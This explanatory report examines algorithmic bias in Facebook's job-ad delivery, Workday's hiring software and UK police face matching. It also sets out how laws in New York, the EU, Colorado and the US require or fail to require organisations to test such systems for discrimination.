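A modest difference in predicted interest can produce an audience as lopsided as the one for mechanics. Suppose Facebook predicts how likely each user is to click, the predictions follow a bell curve for each sex, and men's average is one standard deviation higher. A randomly chosen woman would still have a higher prediction than a randomly chosen man about one time in four. But a small budget pays only for the viewers with the highest predictions. If the advertisement reaches the top 1 percent of men, it reaches only about 0.04 percent of women at the same cutoff, and the audience is 96 percent male. If the budget were large enough to reach the top 20 percent of men, the audience would be 86 percent male. A large employer's campaign might therefore be less skewed than Global Witness's small ones.

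AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes similar purchases in Europe and reports that Facebook decided whom to show an advertisement to as soon as it went live, so the predictions must come largely from earlier advertisements. Sapiezynski told the organisation that the mechanism "predicts that the past will repeat". Women who never see mechanics' jobs can't click on them, so the software gets little evidence that would correct a low prediction.

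### Why checking the settings was not enough

In 2021, Facebook's UK service approved job advertisements that Global Witness had set to exclude women or people over 55. (The group withdrew them before anyone saw them.) A tester at Facebook could have found this problem by submitting job advertisements that excluded women and checking whether the system rejected them. The tester could also have searched live advertisements for improper exclusions. Both checks are sensible, but Global Witness's mechanic advertisement would have passed them because it excluded nobody.

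To find the skew, somebody has to run the advertisement and count who sees it. Each job needs its own count, because the mechanic and nursery nurse audiences would average out to about half female. Facebook already had the figures for this test, because it supplied them to Global Witness.

### The Dutch and French rulings

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, explains that Global Witness's results were enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then failed to rebut. This matters to outside testers, who can measure a disparity but can't inspect the software to explain it. The institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and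 counteract any it finds.

Meta acknowledged during the case that data on gender can be part of the algorithm, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Buying advertisements could not have revealed this. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the complainants, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı that Meta also named age, interests and location at the hearing (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). Global Witness's results had also differed by age, but the institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

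France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion about gender on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that in the French tests, women made up 93 percent of the audience for preschool teachers' jobs and 6 percent of that for mechanics' jobs. Meta said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options", according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

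Meta's main defence is that its software looks for the people most interested in an advertisement. The company told the French watchdog that this is like a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. The comparison has some merit, because an advertisement shown mostly to people who will ignore it brings employers fewer applicants. But in SLPI's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising*, Naomi Hirst of Global Witness points out that a woman who wants to be a mechanic could buy the same magazine as a man. On Facebook she can't ask for the advertisements that the software shows to other people, and she doesn't know what they are.

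Meta also says that it bars advertisers from targeting job advertisements by gender, but that rule doesn't address which users its system delivers them to. In the US, Meta settled a Justice Department case by agreeing to develop a system to reduce disparities in delivery, so it evidently considered some correction feasible. Global Witness notes that the settlement covered only housing advertisements.

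### What a lawsuit can uncover: Workday

Job applicants see only their own results, unlike advertisers, who can see figures on their audience. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The federal court for the Northern District of California describes four other plaintiffs, all over 40, who say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that nearly every employer rejected them without an interview.

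Repeated rejection is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of bias. An applicant doesn't know whether the software produced a score, what the score was or how younger applicants with similar experience fared. Researchers could send out pairs of invented applications, as Kline and colleagues did, but that would test the software and the recruiters together.

A lawsuit can force a company to describe its products and hand over records. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday's filings describe three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. Two companies built them using different data, and each customer decides which to switch on. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday told the court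 that its system had handled about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the relevant period.

An expert who had the scores and the applicants' ages could compare selection rates for each job, as Bommasani and colleagues did for pymetrics, and for each of the three features.

In June 2026 the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday may therefore know the answer to the plaintiffs' main question but not have to reveal it. Privilege generally protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the plaintiffs may still be able to run their own tests if they obtain the raw records.

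No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that allows claims of unequal impact under federal age discrimination law. The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes that could include millions of people. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age group, saying there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in it. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Columbus' BIN 1230 reports that a hearing on the classes is due in March 2027 (*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

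### What outsiders still miss

Outside tests usually cover only the attributes a platform reports or a tester can infer. Bannor suspects that ethnicity also affects who sees job advertisements on Facebook, but says Global Witness's results could show only sex and age. The voter-record method avoids this limit only where such records exist, and only for registered voters.

Systems also change, sometimes because of the investigation. Once LinkedIn had changed its prompts, nobody outside could study the original fault. An investigator should save dated copies of every result. Keeping some test inputs unpublished also lets the investigator check whether an announced fix works on cases the company hasn't seen.

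Incident databases preserve some of this evidence. The AI Incident Database's entry on LinkedIn's prompts includes a copy of the BBC article, so a company building a search feature could find the case and try similar names before release. The database is much less useful for judging how common or serious a problem is. In 2024 copies of its pages, the LinkedIn entry has nine reports and the entry on Facebook's job advertisements has one. Press coverage probably explains the difference better than harm does. The database also doesn't record how often each system worked properly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

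Complaints can mislead a company about which group its system harms more, because some groups complain less often than others. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 1,000 people in group A and 3,000 in group B. If 5 percent of those rejected in group A complain but only 1 percent in group B do, the company receives 50 complaints from A and 30 from B. People may stay silent because they don't know how to complain, expect nothing to come of it, or fear that an employer will hold it against them.

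Many people don't complain because they can't tell that anything happened, and as Napolitano puts it, "People cannot contest what they cannot see". The searcher who typed "Stephanie Williams" could see LinkedIn's prompt, but a woman whom Facebook never shows a mechanic's job sees an ordinary page of other advertisements. This kind of disparity appears only when somebody compares many people's results, and for most private systems only the company has the records to do that.

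## Legal duties to test, and what organisations do with the results

Companies and public bodies hold most of the records that could reveal a disparity, so some laws now require them to test their own systems. An organisation that finds a bias still has to decide what to do about it. In 2024 British police leaders learned that their face-matching software was biased, changed a setting to reduce the bias, and changed it back the following month.

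### How the police search for a face

When police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security or doorbell camera, they can compare it with about 19 million photographs of people held in custody. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns those that score above a *threshold*. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database.

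British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their work affects equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had never tried to find out whether its live face-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, later commissioned a test of the database software. The ministry's *Police* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, says the test was meant to let forces assure themselves that they were meeting the duty.

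*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, describes the test. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database held another picture of the volunteer. In 3,914 it did not, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned anyone.

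| Threshold | Correct matches found | False positives, Black | False positives, Asian | False positives, white | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

The 5.5 percent is the share of searches for a Black person who isn't in the database that return somebody else. It is not the share of Black people in the database whom the software wrongly matches. The harm falls on the person returned, whom police may treat as a suspect. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the search picture, so the high rate for Black faces still harms mainly Black people.

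The software tends to give higher scores to pairs of different people when they are Black or Asian than when they are white. At a threshold of 0.9, no pair of different people in the test scored high enough to count as a match, so the rate of wrong matches was zero for every group. As the threshold falls, wrong matches appear among Black and Asian people before they appear among white people.

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate of wrong matches for Black volunteers is about 137 times the rate for white volunteers. At 0.7 it is only 4.4 times as high, but the gap between the two rates grows from about 5 percentage points to 39. A tester who looked only at ratios would conclude that lowering the threshold made the software fairer, although it greatly increased wrong matches for everyone. The ratio of 137 is also unreliable, because the white rate of 0.04 percent has a standard error just as large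 and probably reflects a single search, but the gap is much too big to be chance.

A higher threshold makes the software miss more correct matches, and the share it misses also varies by group. At a threshold of 0.9, it found 98 percent of the correct matches for Asian volunteers, 91 percent for white volunteers and 87 percent for Black volunteers. A missed match may harm the victim of a crime, though it usually doesn't harm the person the software fails to find.

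The laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9 percent of these candidates but about 1 percent of the arrests. White men would make up 29 percent of the candidates and 69 percent of the arrests. The estimate probably exaggerates the problem for Black women, since they made up a sixth of the test database and presumably far less of the real one.

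### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The Home Office's *Police* (2026) dates the first draft findings to March 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month. According to its documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56 percent to 14 percent.

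The drop from 56 to 14 percent is surprisingly large. Suppose the police had raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 and the system had performed as it did in the laboratory. For 56 percent of searches to return somebody at 0.8, about 55 percent must have had a correct match in the database. At 0.9, about 51 percent of searches would still have returned somebody.

There are two likely reasons for the difference. Police often search with blurred or badly lit pictures, so even a correct match may score below 0.9, in which case the police lost real suspects at the stricter setting. Or the police may have started from a threshold well below 0.8, in which case many of the lost leads pointed to innocent people. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold is in use. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's, so it contains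 more people who look alike.

Before reversing the change, the police could have taken a few hundred leads that disappeared at the higher threshold and checked how many had identified the right person, and in which groups. A count of leads does not show how many were correct. The forces' complaint was serious if most of these leads were right, but if most were wrong, the higher threshold was saving officers' time as well as protecting the public.

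Police forces remained under pressure to produce leads. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the police inspectorate later urged forces to "fully exploit" these facial recognition searches and to run one before closing any investigation that has a suitable image.

### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office mainly argues that the software never decides anything. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and both must treat a match as a lead that needs other evidence. The police reissued their training and guidance after the test. In March 2026 the Home Office added that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches, and that the ministry issues no guidance on it.

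Human review probably prevents many mistakes, but the laboratory did not test it. If officers rejected nine out of ten wrong candidates in every group, the false positive rates at 0.8 would fall to 0.55 percent for Black people and 0.004 percent for white people, but the ratio between them would not change. Officers may reject fewer, because the software shows them the strangers who look most like the suspect.

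By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to documents Wilding and Boffey saw. This is weak reassurance because nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, complained instead about how late it learned of the bias. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says it found out only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. By then about 20 months had passed since the draft findings. For most of that time, only the organisations that wanted more leads knew about the problem.

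The inspectorate examined the safeguards in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a Guardian article about the November report, says that some investigators didn't know that a match was not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

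These findings undermine the claim that human review makes the bias harmless, although they don't show how often review fails. The police justified the lower threshold by pointing to their checks, so when they chose it in 2024, they needed to know how well those checks worked.

### A better algorithm

The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051. With any threshold between those scores, the algorithm would have found every correct match in the test and returned no wrong ones, whatever the person's race, sex or age.

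The new algorithm has smaller gaps between racial groups than the old one even at settings where their overall error rates are similar, so the choice of threshold doesn't fully explain the improvement. When the new algorithm returns a wrong person in 2 percent of searches overall, the rates are 2.4 percent for Black and Asian people and 1.5 percent for white people. When the old one did so in 2.7 percent of searches, the rates were 5.5 percent for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people.

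The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" and says forces can adopt it from 2027. The test results don't support so strong a claim. The laboratory identified the perfect range after seeing the scores, so new pictures will probably produce some scores outside it. The test pictures were also in focus and showed the whole face, but police sometimes search with blurred ones. Only 60 volunteers were Black women. None of them had a false match, but by the rule of three, that is consistent with up to 5 percent of Black women being prone to false matches.

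Officers could still ask for a lower threshold if the new system returns too few leads from poor pictures. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee asks whether police must keep to the settings that showed no significant bias, and whether forces outside the trial are still using the old algorithm. The Home Office has said that the test will inform the recommended settings and that it will monitor fairness in use. It has also said that police can consider changing the settings as "a matter of operational policy".

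Switching to a newer version of the algorithm may have been a simpler remedy, and one available earlier. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the vendor of the old algorithm had since released several better versions.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The British equality duty requires public bodies to consider bias but doesn't prescribe a calculation. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, prescribes one. The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

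If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

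The employer also decides whether the law applies to it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A company that says its recruiters give a score the same weight as an interview doesn't need an audit, and outsiders can't check whether the recruiters really do this.

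For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, students searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without an audit may not use such software or may have decided that its software falls outside the rules. A regulator faces the same difficulty, which is a fault in the law.

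The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, operators sent three quarters of the calls to the wrong place. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because rejected candidates can't tell whether an employer's tool meets the legal definition.

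### What a compliant audit can miss

An employer that follows Local Law 144 exactly can still miss several kinds of disparity. The audit covers sex and race but not age or disability. It can combine data from many jobs, and in some circumstances many employers, which can hide job-level disparities like those researchers found in pymetrics' records. Auditors may leave out very small groups, and they can't classify people whose race or sex is unknown. The audit also starts with the people who applied, so it won't detect that an employer's Facebook advertisements reached few women.

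Audits that compare the share of each group scoring above the median can also miss disparities at higher cutoffs. Suppose two groups have the same median score, but the standard deviation of group B's scores is four fifths that of group A's. Half of each group scores above the median, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only people above a cutoff that 10 percent of group A reaches, about 5.5 percent of group B will reach it, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the impact ratio for interviews will be about 0.55.

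The audit doesn't check whether the scores predict good work. An employer could score candidates at random and report nearly perfect ratios. That employer would not be discriminating, but it would be turning away good candidates for no reason.

City officials had reasons to keep the audit simple. Employers often have no reliable record of who would have done a job well, and a single formula makes audits easier to compare. But the audit should at least use the employer's actual cutoff and give separate results for each job that has enough applicants.

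### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require much more. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit, education and welfare. A company that provides one must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm other fundamental rights, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

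A provider looking for bias by ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation may need information that European privacy law normally restricts. The Act lets providers use it to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as artificial records, won't do. They must limit who can see it, protect people's identities, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period has ended.

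This removes one excuse for not testing, but providers may still lack the data because people can decline to state their ethnicity. The requirement to delete the data also complicates long-term monitoring, because a provider that wants to check for new biases every year may have to collect the data again and justify doing so each time.

Providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and tell the provider if they find a serious risk. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must limit the risk that any biased results will distort the data it later learns from. The Act does not prescribe an alarm or time window, so a provider could choose a monitor that rarely detects anything.

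None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most systems, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A system on the market before its deadline is generally exempt until somebody significantly changes its design, though public authorities have a later deadline for their older systems. Companies therefore have some incentive to release products early and avoid major changes.

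### Draft standard prEN 18283

The Act leaves the details of testing to technical standards. If a company follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the company complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026, and Napolitano describes its requirements.

A provider must identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This list is much longer than New York's and includes sex, race, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. For each risk, the provider chooses and justifies a measure and, before running any tests, sets how much error it will tolerate. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documents. The system counts as acceptable only if the tests show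 that it is.

Fixing the tolerance before a test is valuable. If British police had agreed how large a gap they would accept before the laboratory's test, they could not have settled the question by counting leads afterwards. They could still have changed the limit, but they would have had to admit the change.

Placing the burden of proof on the provider also changes the effect of a small sample. Under an ordinary significance test, a provider benefits from testing few people, because it will probably find no significant gap. Suppose instead that it must show that the gap in selection rates is below 5 percentage points. It tests 200 people in each group, and both groups have selection rates near 50 percent, with no measured gap. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −10 to 10 points, so the provider fails. Even with no measured gap, it would need about 770 people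 per group to pass.

One weakness of the draft is that it requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing the effects on people. In police face matching, the output is a list of candidates, while the effects include who gets questioned or arrested. A provider could therefore meet the requirements without learning that officers mistake matches for evidence.

Napolitano's main criticism is that companies will still choose what counts as fair and that the public won't see what they chose. The bias profile goes to the authorities but not to the people the system is used to assess. Most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit will also assess their own compliance, without an outside audit. New York requires very little analysis, but it does require an outside auditor and a public summary. The EU plans to require much more analysis and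 keep most of it private.

### Colorado and US federal policy

Colorado came closest to a similar law in the United States. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that make important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Organisations using those systems would have had to assess their impact every year. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments. It emphasises telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and letting people correct mistakes or ask for human review. These rights may help someone who knows a decision was wrong, but they are much less useful for finding a pattern across many applicants.

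Federal policy has moved in the same direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop, as far as the law allows, using liability for unequal impact, and the proposal to withdraw the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule follows from that policy. In another order in December 2025, he criticised Colorado's law by name and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reports that advocates are concerned federal policies could hinder states from regulating discriminatory AI.

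The president can't repeal a statute, and the Civil Rights Act still prohibits employment practices with an unjustified unequal impact. Applicants can sue even if federal agencies won't, and some have sued Workday. But a lawsuit usually comes years after the decisions, and few rejected applicants have the evidence or money to bring one. Companies therefore have less reason to look for unequal impact than they did in 2024.

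### Does a duty to test change behaviour?

There is reasonable evidence that tests can lead to improvements. The British test exposed a large disparity, and the Home Office then tested and bought a much fairer algorithm. Essex Police paused its live face-recognition cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The Home Office now plans a law requiring independent bias tests of police technology, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

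Comparing companies gives clearer evidence about the effect of publicity. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' software that identifies a person's sex from a photograph. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21 to 2 percent at Microsoft, from 35 to 4 percent at Face++ and from 35 to 17 percent at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31 and 23 percent for the same group. Five companies are a small sample, and nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos before, so the comparison doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvement. Publicity is still a plausible explanation for such rapid change, and no law had required the companies to act.

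The argument that mandatory testing mostly produces paperwork rests on New York's experience. The law created a market for audits, but few employers published one, and the city hardly enforced the law. Complying can also hurt an employer, because a published ratio below 0.8 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The fine for not complying is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of use can count as a separate violation. If the city is unlikely to notice, a company with a biased tool has good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. Published audits may therefore come disproportionately from companies with good results.

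Company managers can have a reason to avoid testing, because if they find a disparity they may have to fix it, explain it to customers or disclose it in court. If they never test, they can truthfully say that nobody knew of a problem. Some companies therefore test through their lawyers to keep the results confidential. Others may test only the measure on which they expect to do well.

The British case supports both sides. The equality duty led to a test and probably helped produce a better algorithm, but it didn't stop the police from restoring a biased setting. Parliamentary scrutiny, the regulator's complaint and the plans for a new law all came after the results became public. The Home Office had already bought the replacement algorithm by then, so publicity didn't cause every improvement.

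A testing law is more likely to change behaviour if a regulator receives the results directly and can require a response. It also helps if organisations benefit from testing honestly. Under California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, a court deciding a discrimination claim can consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that tested carefully and fixed the problems it found is therefore in a better position than one that never tested. Ignoring a bias that the tests found makes a claim harder to defend.
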